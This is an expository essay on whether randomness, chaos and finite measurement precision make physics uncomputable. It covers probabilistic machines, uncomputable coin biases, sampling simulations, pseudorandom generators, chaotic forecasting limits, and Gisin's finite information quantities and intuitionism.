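Levin warned in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (1971) against concluding that random choices never solve an otherwise unsolvable problem. The 1956 theorem covers only tasks with a single right answer. The task of printing some uncomputable sequence has uncountably many, and flipping a coin endlessly produces one with probability 1.

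Rumyantsev and Shen describe a less obvious example, discovered by N. V. Petri. The task is to print an endless list of whole numbers g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on such that for every computable function f, there is some n where g(n) is larger than f(n). A machine cannot do this by running a program for f on the input n and printing a larger number, because some programs never halt on some inputs. If the machine waited for one of them, it would print no more of the list.

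Péter Gács solved this with a puzzle about fireworks. A customer suspects that a shop sells duds and wants either to catch it selling one or to go home with a firework that works. Testing a firework uses it up. She picks a random whole number k from 0 to 99, tests k fireworks, and if they all work, takes the next one home untested. She fails only if firework k + 1 is the first dud. The shop doesn't know k, so however it arranges the duds, the chance of this is at most 1 percent.

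In the machine, each firework is a run of f on some input, and a dud is a run that never halts. To test a run, the machine prints zeros for as long as the run continues. If the run never halts, the list is all zeros, which is acceptable because f has no value for that input and g need not exceed it. To take a run home, the machine waits for the result and prints a larger number. The machine can handle all programs in parallel and allow each a smaller chance of failure than the last, so that the total chance of failure is as small as we like.

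Coin flips don't help with every task of this kind. Levin showed that no probabilistic machine has a positive chance of printing a list of numbers that exceeds every computable function from some point on. Another example is sorting all programs into two groups, with those that halt and print 0 in the first, those that halt and print 1 in the second, and all others in either. Infinitely many sortings are acceptable, but a theorem that Brattka and colleagues cite implies that a machine with a coin succeeds with probability 0.

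Their own main example, finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, is more practical. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. If the payoffs are real numbers that a program can read only through approximations, no deterministic program finds an equilibrium for every game. A machine with random bits has a positive chance of finding one, and it detects when an attempt has failed. Randomness can therefore add to what a computer can do, though it doesn't help with a question that has only one right answer.

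### Coins with an uncomputable bias

The program that replaced the probabilistic machine had to calculate the probability of each branch, which it can still do if the coin lands heads with probability 1/3, 1/√2 or any other computable number. Ord and Kieu show that the argument fails when the bias is uncomputable, because tossing the coin repeatedly then reveals a number that no program can calculate.

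The method is to toss the coin n times and use the fraction of heads as an estimate of the bias p. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the estimate is off by 2⁻ᵏ or more is at most the variance divided by the square of that error, or 4ᵏ/(4n). An error below 2⁻¹⁰, with a chance of failure of at most 1 in 128, takes 2²⁵ tosses, or about 34 million. Each further binary digit of accuracy takes four times as many tosses. Fifty digits take 2¹⁰⁵ tosses, or about 4 × 10³¹, which would take more than 10¹⁵ years at a billion tosses per second.

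An accurate estimate may still leave the digits uncertain. If the estimate is 0.01111111 in binary and the error could be as large as 1/16, the true value may begin with 0.011 or with 0.100, so even the first digit is uncertain. Ord and Kieu's machine keeps tossing the coin until both a 0 and a 1 appear between the digit it needs and the limit of its accuracy. This can take a long time, but it happens eventually with probability 1 unless the expansion of p ends in the same digit repeated forever. With a coin of bias χ, the machine could answer any halting question with as small a chance of error as the user wants. This doesn't contradict the 1956 theorem, which assumes a fair coin.

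Arrighi and Dowek had to assume computable constants in their theorem, because working out the digits of an uncomputable one would be hypercomputation. If the probability that a certain particle decays in one way rather than another were uncomputable, for instance, every laboratory that worked out its digits would find the same ones. That would refute even the modest physical Church-Turing thesis.

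Such a constant would probably be useless for anything else. Ord and Kieu note that to compute a particular function, the experimenter must know what the number encodes, and the digits of an arbitrary uncomputable number give information only about that number. Making a coin with a chosen uncomputable bias would be harder still. A qubit can have any bias, but measurement destroys its state and quantum theory forbids copying it, so the experimenter must prepare a new qubit for every toss, and the preparations will vary. Tossing coins of varying bias is equivalent to tossing one coin with the average bias, so the variation alone is harmless. But the average would have to be exactly right, which requires exact knowledge of how the controls vary and how they affect the qubit. Ord and Kieu think this is unlikely to be possible.

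They also point out that almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so it would seem to take a separate physical principle to make the biases in nature computable. This argument assumes that a bias in nature has infinitely many exact digits. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) notes that a bias can encode infinitely many bits, but that they are accessible only indirectly, through the outcomes of tosses. No finite number of tosses can therefore settle whether a bias is computable. Rounding an uncomputable bias to 60 binary digits has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of changing any outcome in a million tosses.

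### Simulating radioactive decay by sampling

A program with a supply of fair random bits can simulate a random process by sampling if the probabilities are computable. For example, it could simulate 1,000 atoms of nitrogen-13, whose half-life is about ten minutes (taken here as exactly ten). Each atom survives a given minute with probability 2⁻¹ᐟ¹⁰, or about 0.933, so it decays in that minute with probability p = 0.06697 to five places. In binary, p begins 0.00010001001.

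To decide whether an atom decays in the next minute, the program tosses its fair coin repeatedly and compares each result with the corresponding binary digit of p, stopping at the first difference. The atom decays if the coin shows 0 where p has a 1, and survives if the coin shows 1 where p has a 0. The first 1 in p is the fourth digit, so the program stops there with probability 1/16, and the atom decays. The next 1 is the eighth digit, which adds 1/256 to the probability of decay. Each later 1 adds its own place value in the same way, so the total probability of decay is p.

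The probability is exactly right, even though p has infinitely many digits, because the program can calculate another digit whenever it needs one. The average number of tosses needed is two, though no fixed number would always be enough. Simulating all 1,000 atoms for ten minutes takes about 15,000 tosses. In the first minute, 67 atoms decay on average, and in about 95 percent of runs the number is between 51 and 83. After ten minutes, about 500 atoms are left, usually between 470 and 530. Real samples vary by the same amounts, and someone who saw only the lists of decay times could not tell which came from the program.

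This method works for more than independent atoms. Levin proved that a computer with a fair coin can sample a random process with endless records if and only if the distribution of those records is computable. To sample it, a program must turn the coin tosses into an endless record with probability 1, and its records must have exactly the process's distribution.

Quantum theory predicts only the distribution of runs, so a program that samples from this distribution reproduces everything the theory predicts. Someone who thinks that reality is not computable can object that the program has not reproduced what happened, since an atom that decayed after 17 minutes in the real sample may decay after four in the simulation. But a second sample of real nitrogen-13 would not reproduce the first one either. If a simulation had to match the actual run, even an identical copy of the system would fail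 to simulate it. The same standard, matching the distribution, appears in Deutsch's principle and in Richard Feynman's well-known lecture on simulating physics.

This reply does not refute the claim that no program prints the actual outcome sequence. It also depends on quantum theory being complete. If a hidden-variable theory is correct, something determined that the atom would decay after 17 minutes, and the sampling program omits that factor.

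The random bits come from outside the algorithm, so the computer isn't doing the simulation alone. Without them, a program can still calculate the probability of every possible record, much as Szudzik's models describe all the possible histories together, but it can't select a record at random.

### What changes with pseudorandom bits

Most simulations use a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. The simulated run is computable, but the distribution of runs no longer exactly matches that of the random process. With a 256-bit seed, a generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different strings of a million bits, out of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ that fair tosses could produce. Anyone with unlimited time could distinguish its output from fair tosses by trying every seed.

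Bendersky and colleagues showed in 2014 that this difference can affect a physical prediction. In their experiment, a computer controls a source that emits particles one at a time. For each particle, the computer chooses between spin up and spin down along the z axis in one version, and between the two directions along the x axis in the other. If the choices are fair coin tosses, quantum theory gives both versions the same description, called a mixed state, and no measurement can distinguish them. If an algorithm makes the choices instead, Bob, who receives the particles, can distinguish the versions. He measures the spin along z for every odd-numbered particle and along x for every even-numbered one. One of his two records then repeats the computer's choices and is computable, while the other is a series of fair coin tosses. Bob can identify the computable record, and therefore which version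 the computer ran, by searching through all programs, as described earlier. The search takes a finite time, and he can make the chance of error as small as he likes. In a simple model of noise, a modified search works even if about a fifth of the results in the computable record are wrong.

Bendersky and colleagues conclude that only a quantum source of randomness can prepare a true mixed state. The search that detects the difference is far too slow for any laboratory, however, so the practical question is whether a fast test could detect it. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no test that runs in a feasible time can distinguish its output from fair coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Feasible means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the seed. A secure generator is good enough for any simulation that runs in a feasible time.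 If the simulated atoms decayed noticeably faster with pseudorandom bits than with random ones, the simulation would be a fast test that detects the difference, and the generator would not be secure.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Suppose a generator expands a 256-bit seed into 512 bits. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed seed produces a given 512-bit string by running the generator. If P equaled NP, a computer could also quickly determine whether any such seed exists. The generator's output always has one, while a string of 512 fair coin tosses has one with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁶. The computer could therefore tell the two apart, and the generator would not be secure. The same argument applies to every generator.

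P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described what a solution could do to encryption. On November 23, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that only add and multiply. Researchers had regarded this as a warmup for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not prove that secure generators exist. It would mean that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard in the worst case, whereas a secure generator's output must be hard to distinguish from fair tosses for typical seeds.

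## Why a chaotic system can be computable and still impossible to forecast

A pseudorandom generator follows a deterministic rule, yet its output looks random. Many physical systems, including the weather, a double pendulum and three stars orbiting one another, behave similarly and are called chaotic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), there is no agreed definition of chaos, but every proposed definition applies to deterministic models.

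The best-known feature of chaos is sensitive dependence: two copies of a system that start almost identically soon differ greatly. A small gap d between them typically grows to about d·e^(λt) after a time t. Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow, and a positive λ is the usual sign of chaos. The formula applies only while the gap is small, because the gap can't grow forever. Two pendulums, for example, can't end up farther apart than their rods allow. And because λ is an average, errors can shrink in some states even when λ is positive, so some forecasts are much easier than others.

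### How many digits a forecast needs

Suppose a forecaster wants an error of at most ε at time t. The starting error d must then satisfy d·e^(λt) ≤ ε, so d can be at most ε·e^(−λt). The number of decimal places this requires in the starting data is

log₁₀(1/d) = log₁₀(1/ε) + λt/2.303.

The first term is the accuracy of the forecast itself. The second is the extra accuracy needed because of chaos, which grows only in proportion to t. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) cites a figure for the solar system, where errors grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 5 million years. At that rate, a forecast for 100 million years ahead needs starting data about 9 digits more accurate than the forecast, and one for 200 million years ahead needs about 17.

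An astronomer can't hope to measure 17 more digits, because each one requires a measurement ten times as fine, but a program that receives the starting state as computable real numbers can calculate them with only a little more running time. If a program can calculate one step of a process to any requested accuracy, it can do the same for two steps by calculating the first accurately enough, and so on for any number of steps. A chaotic law with computable starting data therefore has a computable result at every later time. The limited precision of measurement rules out long forecasts but doesn't affect whether the process is computable.

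Spandl's *Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval* (2010) examines how much precision is needed to repeatedly apply a rule that turns one number into the next. It gives an algorithm with a guaranteed error bound and proves that the number of digits the algorithm must carry grows in proportion to the number of steps, at a rate tied to the Lyapunov exponent. No other algorithm can do better by this measure, but a poorly designed one can do much worse. The main example is the logistic map, x → μx(1 − x), where μ is a fixed number up to 4. For μ = 2, the orbit (the sequence of values) settles at 1/2 and actual errors die out. But a program that tracks the possible error by inserting upper and lower bounds into the formula still loses one binary digit per step. Spandl avoids this loss by rearranging the calculation.

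The proportional rule assumes that errors can't grow arbitrarily fast. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded the modern study of chaos, considered fluids in which they can, because small eddies change faster than large ones. *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021) quotes his argument that some deterministic flows have "an intrinsic finite range of predictability". If the first tenfold improvement in the data extended a forecast by a day, the next by half a day and the next by a quarter, and so on, no amount of improvement could extend it by more than two days. The later state would then not depend continuously on the starting state, and no program could calculate it from approximations. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* stresses that whether any equations of fluid flow behave like this is a hard mathematical problem.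 In a real fluid, viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, which should keep the growth rate finite.

### The doubling map

The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, is about the simplest chaotic rule. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and deletes the digit that crosses the binary point, so 0.101101… becomes 0.01101… and then 0.1101…. The gap between two nearby numbers doubles at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69.

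Each step uses up one binary digit of the starting value. Someone who knows 50 digits can follow the orbit for about 50 steps, with less and less accuracy, after which they know nothing about its position. If x is a position along a one-meter rod, 50 binary digits locate it to within 10⁻¹⁵ meters, roughly the size of a proton. Measuring twice as finely would extend the forecast by one step.

Now let x be √2 − 1. Its value after a million steps is the number whose binary digits are those of √2 − 1 from the 1,000,001st onward. A program can calculate these digits, so the orbit is computable however far we follow it. (The map's jump at x = 1/2, which would make it uncomputable as a real function, disappears if x marks a position around a circle, where 0 and 1 are the same point.)

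An ordinary computer gets this orbit badly wrong. The usual format, double precision, stores at most 53 significant binary digits of a number. As the map deletes digits at the front, the computer fills the end with zeros, until only zeros are left. Li (2018), in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, proves that every orbit computed this way reaches 0 and stays there, after about 53 steps on average for a random start and 1,074 at most. In exact mathematics, almost no starting value ever reaches 0, and a typical orbit spends equal time in equal parts of the interval. The computer performs every step without rounding, but it can store only fractions with finitely many binary digits, and the true orbits of those fractions do end at 0.

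The example separates three kinds of failure that people often confuse. The first is a failure of data. If we know only 50 digits of x, no computer can tell us where the orbit is at step 60. The second is a failure of arithmetic. If we know that x is exactly √2 − 1 but use double precision, the computer will probably report 0 at step 60, and a program that stores more digits corrects the error. The third is a failure of computability, which would mean that no program could give the orbit even with exact data and unlimited memory. The doubling map fails in this way only if x itself is uncomputable. If x is χ, the number whose digits encode the answers to all halting questions, the orbit reveals those answers one at a time, but only because the map shifts digits that x already contained. Whether nature contains exact starting values of this kind is a question about real numbers rather than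 chaos.

In most chaotic systems, rounding adds errors. *Global Orbit Patterns for Dynamical Systems On Finite Sets* (2009) reports that when the logistic map with μ = 4 was run in double precision from 1,000 random starts, 596 of the orbits ended at 0, a point that nearby true orbits move away from. A number format has finitely many values, so every orbit a computer calculates in it by a fixed rule must eventually repeat. More precise formats delay the repetition, but the longest cycle grows only as the square root of the number of available values, according to *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025). A million times as many values therefore give cycles about a thousand times as long.

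### Runs with thousands of digits

The standard test case for how far a real computer can follow a chaotic system is a set of three equations that Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of a heated fluid. Liao and Wang (2013), in *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*, cite a comparison of 29 standard methods, which agreed up to about time 17 in single precision and time 35 in double precision. Liao and Wang reached time 10,000 by carrying 4,180 decimal digits and approximating each small step with a formula of 3,500 terms. The computation took 1,200 processors a little over nine days.

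A run of this length requires starting data accurate to about 4,000 digits, or 0.4 digits per unit of time, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.92. Liao and Wang had this accuracy because they chose exact starting values of x = −15.8, y = −17.48 and z = 35.64. They repeated the run with 4,515 digits and a longer formula, and the results agreed. This is strong evidence that the orbit is right, but it doesn't guarantee an error bound as Spandl's method does. *Influence of round-off errors on the reliability of numerical simulations* (2017) presents the result as support for Lorenz's view that numerical approximations can converge to the true chaotic solution over any finite time.

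The method determines whether such a run is practical, so a particular program can be too slow to calculate an orbit even though the orbit is computable. Liao and Wang quote an estimate that a common textbook method would need 3.1 × 10¹⁶⁰ years to reach time 1,000.

No real fluid follows the calculated orbit for that long. Random molecular motion makes the temperature of any body of air fluctuate, and Liao and Wang estimate the fluctuation at about one part in 10¹⁹ for a cube of air 10 kilometers on a side. When they changed the starting value of z by 10⁻²⁰ and ran the equations again, the new orbit separated from the old one near time 51, close to the time expected from a loss of 0.4 digits per unit of time. They conclude that chaotic trajectories are "essentially uncertain" in physics over long times. This conclusion applies to fluids, not to the equations, which have a definite solution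 at time 10,000 that Liao and Wang computed.

Boekholt and colleagues found a similar limit for three bodies under Newtonian gravity. They simulated 1,212 systems of three equal masses, released from rest, until one mass escaped. Then they reversed all the velocities. Newton's laws work the same forwards and backwards in time, so an accurate simulation should return to its starting point. At close to double precision, about half of the systems failed to return. That share fell slowly, roughly halving with every ten extra decimal digits of accuracy.

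Boekholt and colleagues applied this test to systems of three black holes, each with a million times the mass of the sun, about one parsec (3.3 light-years) apart. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ times the Planck length, which is roughly 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ meters. Many physicists doubt that shorter distances have any physical meaning. Up to 5 percent of these triples would need an accuracy finer than the Planck length to pass, and the researchers call them fundamentally unpredictable.

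The 5 percent figure is for systems without overall rotation. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, expected rotation to lower the figure but found it rose to about 30 percent, partly because rotating triples last longer, so errors have more time to grow. They estimate 37 percent for triples of asteroids and 49 percent for triples of dust grains. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) compared starting positions that differed by 1/320 of a Planck length and still found regular regions among the chaotic ones. In a regular region, a disturbance that small doesn't change the outcome.

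A system that is "fundamentally unpredictable" in this sense can still be computable. The 2020 results imply that with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁷⁰, only about 1 percent of the systems failed to return to their starting positions, so the simulations retraced most of the systems that are supposedly unpredictable because of the Planck length. The simulations contain no quantum physics. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart assume that nature disturbs positions by about a Planck length. They add that the gravity of other bodies usually disturbs a triple more than this, so real forecasts fail even sooner.

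### What an inaccurate simulation still gets right

Meteorologists and astronomers rely on simulations that diverge from the true orbit early on. One justification is shadowing, in which an inaccurate orbit can stay close to the exact orbit from a slightly different starting point.

For example, suppose a calculation of the doubling map makes an error of at most δ at each step. Since the map doubles the gap between nearby values, an error e at the first step has the same effect as changing the starting value by e/2, an error e at the second step has the same effect as changing it by e/4, and so on. We can therefore absorb all the errors by shifting the starting value by at most δ(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = δ. The same sum, started at any later step, shows that the exact orbit from the shifted start always stays within δ of the calculated one.

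The shadowing lemma of Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen generalizes this. For any distance ε, there is an error δ such that every orbit calculated with errors below δ per step stays within ε of some exact orbit. *Shadowing Lemma and Chaotic Orbit Determination* (2015) states that the system must be hyperbolic, meaning that at every point, gaps between nearby orbits either grow or shrink along each basic direction, at a rate that stays above some fixed positive minimum.

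Few realistic systems are hyperbolic, as Liao and Wang point out, but shadowing can still hold for a limited time. Hammel and colleagues showed in 1987 that a calculated orbit of the logistic map with μ = 3.8 stays within 10⁻⁸ of an exact one for ten million steps, a result restated in *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)* (2016). According to *Efficient method for detection of periodic orbits in chaotic maps and flows* (2007), long shadows don't exist in systems where the number of stretching directions changes along the orbit.

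A simulation's long-run averages can be misleading even when the simulation has a perfect shadow. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) argues that shadowing makes these averages reliable in principle, because they nearly equal the averages along some exact orbit. However, that exact orbit may be very unusual. For example, when double precision drives the doubling map to 0, the calculated orbit is itself an exact orbit, so it has a perfect shadow. Its long-run average is 0, whereas a typical orbit averages 1/2.

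Forecasters therefore also rely on ensembles, which are sets of runs from slightly different starting states. If it rains in Washington in 30 percent of the runs, they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. The individual runs needn't match the real weather, as long as the whole set has the right spread of outcomes. Boekholt and colleagues tested this idea by comparing how long their triples lasted at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and at 10⁻⁷⁰. Many individual triples had completely different lifetimes in the two sets, but they found no significant difference between the two distributions in a standard statistical test (p = 0.72). They note that this kind of reliability still lacks a sound theoretical basis.

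Limited numerical precision can also distort the statistics of a chaotic simulation. In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) followed every single-precision number from 0 to 1, more than a billion in all, through four chaotic maps. Rounding makes separate orbits merge permanently. For the logistic map with μ = 4, the orbits occupied fewer than a million of these numbers after 100 steps. Statistics that were accurate at first drifted from the correct values, so running a simulation for longer could make its averages less accurate. Rounding up or down at random often delayed the drift, but it made no difference to the doubling map, which involves no rounding. They see this as a reason to collect statistics from many short runs instead of a few long ones.

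### From quantum uncertainty to everyday events

Chaos can magnify quantum uncertainty as well as errors in measurement and arithmetic. In quantum theory, a ball can't have both an exact position and an exact momentum. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimate how quickly this matters in billiards. For a ball with a radius of 2.9 centimeters that travels about a meter between collisions, the smallest possible uncertainty in where it will strike the next ball is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ meters. Each collision multiplies this uncertainty by about 70, because a small change in the point of contact changes the angle at which the ball leaves. After eight collisions, the uncertainty is as large as the ball's radius, and quantum theory no longer determines which ball it will hit next.

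The same estimate gives 25 collisions for bumper cars and less than one for the molecules of air or water. Fluids can amplify molecular randomness to much larger scales. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) finds that, in a simplified model of turbulence, thermal noise can affect the largest eddies within a few eddy turnover times.

Albrecht and Phillips trace a coin toss to quantum theory. Random molecular motion in nerve cells makes the timing of a flip uncertain by about a millisecond, which changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn. They admit that this model leaves out significant factors and call it a plausibility argument. Their broader claim, that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin, is much harder to establish case by case.

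*Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical* estimates that Hyperion, a chaotically tumbling moon of Saturn, would be in a superposition of very different orientations after about 20 years if it were isolated. The paper takes 42 days as the time in which errors in the moon's orientation grow by a factor of e. It also compares the scale of the moon's motion with Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, and gets a ratio of about 10⁷⁷. Because the errors grow exponentially, the time is proportional to the logarithm of this ratio, and the estimate is 42 days times ln 10⁷⁷.

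Astronomers never see Hyperion pointing in two directions at once. In *Why We Don't Need Quantum Planetary Dynamics*, Zurek and Paz attribute this to decoherence, in which the moon's constant interaction with its surroundings destroys the interference between different orientations. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) agrees that the environment, and not just Hyperion's size, makes it behave classically. However, decoherence doesn't determine which direction astronomers find the moon pointing in.

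Some philosophers have concluded from such cases that chaos makes the everyday world indeterministic. As an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article presents their argument, quantum theory limits how precisely a starting state can be specified, and chaos expands this small region of possible states into a large one, so the same start can lead to different futures. The article objects that friction may damp a disturbance before it grows, so each system needs its own analysis. A more important objection is that a limit on precision doesn't by itself make events random. The Schrödinger equation is deterministic, and it keeps two nearly identical quantum states exactly as similar as they were. Chance enters only if measurements, or interactions like those with Hyperion's surroundings, have undetermined results. In Bohmian mechanics these results are determined, and chaos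 magnifies differences in the particles' starting positions.

If quantum results are undetermined, the argument from randomness also applies outside the laboratory, because chaos amplifies those results. An endless record of coin tosses or of Hyperion's orientations would then be uncomputable with probability 1, like the outcome sequence of a quantum coin, as long as earlier results never made the next one nearly certain. The uncomputability would come entirely from the quantum results, not from the chaos. Forecasting would also be more strictly limited than in a classical system. *Unpredictability, information, and chaos* notes that better data can restore predictability in a classical system because the missing information exists somewhere, whereas no record of a quantum result exists before the measurement.

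A system that amplifies small disturbances can still be simulated by sampling. A program that adds random disturbances with the right probabilities could get the frequency of storms right. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that a butterfly might cause a thunderstorm on the other side of the world but would almost certainly not change the average number of thunderstorms.

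## Finite measurement precision and whether nature contains real numbers

In the doubling map, an uncomputable starting value produces an uncomputable orbit, because each step brings another of its digits to the front. Classical physics appears to supply such values everywhere. The strongest argument from precision therefore starts with exact states and leaves measurement out:

1. The exact state of a classical system is a list of real numbers, such as the position and momentum of each particle.
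2. There are uncountably many real numbers but only countably many finite descriptions, whether programs, formulas or sentences.
3. If nature picks the starting state at random from a continuous range, then with probability 1 no program generates its digits and no finite text identifies it.
4. Chaotic motion magnifies those digits until they affect visible events. An endless record of such a system can therefore be uncomputable even though its laws are deterministic and computable.

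In *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (Gisin, 2018), the physicist Nicolas Gisin uses an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show how much information one real number can hold. The example is a list of every string of symbols in every human language, each followed by two binary digits: 01 if it is a question whose answer is yes, 10 if the answer is no, and 00 if it isn't a yes-or-no question. Written in binary, the whole list forms the digits of a single number that contains the answer to every yes-or-no question. Gisin calls real numbers "monsters" and suggests that "random numbers" would be a better name, since the digits of almost all of them have no pattern.

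### What a measurement leaves open

The limited precision of measurement, which the popular argument relies on, does nothing to support this stronger version. Suppose a ruler gives the length of a pencil as 12.3 centimeters, to within half a millimeter. That interval contains 12.3, which is computable, and 12.3 + χ/100, which is not, because the digits of χ encode the answers to the halting problem. With a finer ruler, we can divide χ by a larger power of ten. Every interval, however short, contains infinitely many numbers of both kinds, so no measurement can show which kind nature uses. (The finite-precision objection to the Kochen-Specker theorem exploits a similar fact about directions.)

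The claim that a physical quantity has an uncomputable value with probability 1 doesn't settle whether such values exist in nature, because it assumes that the quantity can take any value in a continuum, with the probability spread smoothly over it. If physical quantities could take only computable values, the probability of a computable value would be 1.

Max Born questioned in 1955 whether classical mechanics is deterministic. Del Santo and Gisin (2019), in *Physics without Determinism*, quote his example of the statement that a length is exactly π centimeters. Born thought this statement would have a physical meaning only if one could distinguish π from its first n decimals for every n. No experiment can do this, because n can always exceed the precision of the instrument. π is computable, so his doubt was about exact values in general, not only uncomputable ones.

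*Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026) traces the standard view that classical physics is deterministic to the assumptions that the equations have only one solution for each starting state and that this state is infinitely precise. Dropping the second assumption leaves the equations unchanged but allows more than one future.

### Digits that become definite over time

Gisin and Flavio Del Santo reject the assumption that physical quantities have infinitely precise values, because they think a finite volume of space can contain only a finite amount of information. They first considered simpler replacements for the real numbers. Cutting every number off after a fixed number of decimals would make physics depend on the choice of units. If only fractions were allowed, a perfect square with sides of length 1 could not exist, because its diagonal, √2, is not a fraction. They also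 considered keeping the computable numbers and replacing the rest with random ones, but found this ad hoc.

One could instead keep only the computable numbers. A finite program can generate every digit of such a number, as a short one does for √2, so each starting value would contain finite information and still have every digit fixed. With computable laws, such a world would be deterministic and computable. Finite information alone therefore doesn't imply chance.

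Del Santo and Gisin's own proposal does include chance. They replace real numbers with "finite information quantities", which work as follows:

1. Write a quantity between 0 and 1 in binary.
2. Give each digit a propensity, a fraction from 0 to 1 that measures its objective tendency to become 1. A digit with propensity 1 is definitely 1, and a digit with propensity 0 is definitely 0. At 1/2, neither value is favored.
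3. The leading digits are definite. After them may come some digits that lean one way, with a propensity of 0.7, for example. In the simplest case, all digits beyond a certain place have propensity 1/2.
4. A digit with propensity q contains 1 − H(q) bits of information, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). This is 1 bit for a definite digit and 0 for a digit at 1/2. The total over all digits must be finite.
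5. As time passes, the propensities change until they reach 0 or 1, and the digits become definite.

For example, the propensities 1, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.7, 1/2, 1/2 and so on describe a quantity that begins 0.101 and will probably continue with two more 1s. It contains 3 + 0.53 + 0.12 = 3.65 bits.

Gisin applies the idea to the doubling map, letting the left half of the interval stand for rain and the right half for sun. If the first 100 digits are definite at the start, they fix the weather for the first 100 steps. The weather at step 150 is still undetermined, and two systems with identical propensities may differ by then. Gisin argues that this theory makes the same predictions as ordinary classical mechanics, since nobody could have known the later digits. He compares real numbers to the particle positions in Bohmian mechanics because both act as hidden variables that make an indeterministic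 theory deterministic. In the deterministic version, he writes, all the chance outcomes were settled at the big bang.

The proposal replaces uncomputable states with genuine chance. In standard classical mechanics, all the digits exist from the beginning and form an uncomputable sequence with probability 1. In Gisin and Del Santo's version, the state has a finite description at every moment, but the digits that chance keeps adding form an uncomputable sequence with probability 1, like the results of a quantum coin. The endless weather record is equally uncomputable in both. In their version, however, a program could be given the complete present state and use random bits to sample the future from it.

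### The link to intuitionistic mathematics

Numbers that develop over time already had a place in intuitionism, the approach to mathematics that L. E. J. Brouwer founded in the early twentieth century. Brouwer's choice sequences are endless sequences whose terms are created one at a time, either by a rule or by free choice. A statement about a term that doesn't exist yet may be neither true nor false, so intuitionists reject the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or not true. In *From Quantum Cryptography to Intuitionism and beyond* (Gisin, 2026), Gisin recalls that Carl Posy told him after a talk in Jerusalem that he was reinventing intuitionism, which is how he learned of the connection. Gisin thinks, for example, that the temperature in Geneva exactly ten years from now has no value at present.

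For Brouwer, the choices take place in a mathematician's mind. Bentzen, Del Santo and Gisin (2025), in *Naturalistic intuitionism for physics*, attribute them to nature instead. Random processes supply bits r(1), r(2) and so on, and a law f turns them into a sequence:

α(n + 1) = f(r(1), …, r(n), n, α(n)).

If f ignores the random bits, the sequence is computable. Bentzen and colleagues leave open how much of the mathematics that physicists use would survive. Intuitionists usually add the principle that any property of a choice sequence must depend on only finitely many of its terms, which contradicts some classical theorems.

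Bentzen and colleagues also find it plausible that a Turing machine can simulate all physical phenomena if the universe contains finite information. They present this as a consequence of Church's thesis, but that thesis is about what a person can calculate by following rules. Finite information also isn't enough to guarantee that a simulation is possible, because Arrighi and Dowek's examples include worlds with finitely many states per region and uncomputable laws. And if random events keep adding digits, the machine would also need random bits.

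### Objections and replies

Callegaro, Pennecchi and Bich (2020) raised an objection about units in *Comment on "Physics without determinism"*, showing that changing the unit of measurement changes the information in a finite information quantity. For example, take a quantity with three binary digits, 0.00b, where b has propensity 1/2. In a unit one-third as large, its value is three times as great, which is 0.000 if b is 0 and 0.011 if b is 1. The last two digits always agree, but a list of propensities records only that each digit has propensity 1/2, which would also allow 0.001 and 0.010.

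Del Santo and Gisin (2020), in their *Reply*, accepted the criticism of independent digits but kept the requirement of finite information. They proposed linking the digits by majority vote. In their model, nature produces one random bit at each step, and digit n is whichever value occurs more often among the last k bits, where k is odd. If k is 3 and the last two bits were both 1, the next digit is certain to be 1. The digit after that depends on one existing bit and two future ones, so it has a propensity of 3/4 of being 1. All later digits depend only on future bits and have a propensity of 1/2. The rule therefore produces determined, biased and undetermined digits from fair random bits alone. They left open how to choose k, which may depend on the system.

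By 2026, Gisin was describing finite information quantities as "Nice, but not real mathematics" and preferred the intuitionistic version. He also conceded that he had confused new digits with new information. If a quantity lies between 0.01111110 and 0.10000001, for example, one more bit of information can change every digit. Gisin credits the correction to Gilles Brassard and colleagues, who found the same mistake in Turing's 1936 paper.

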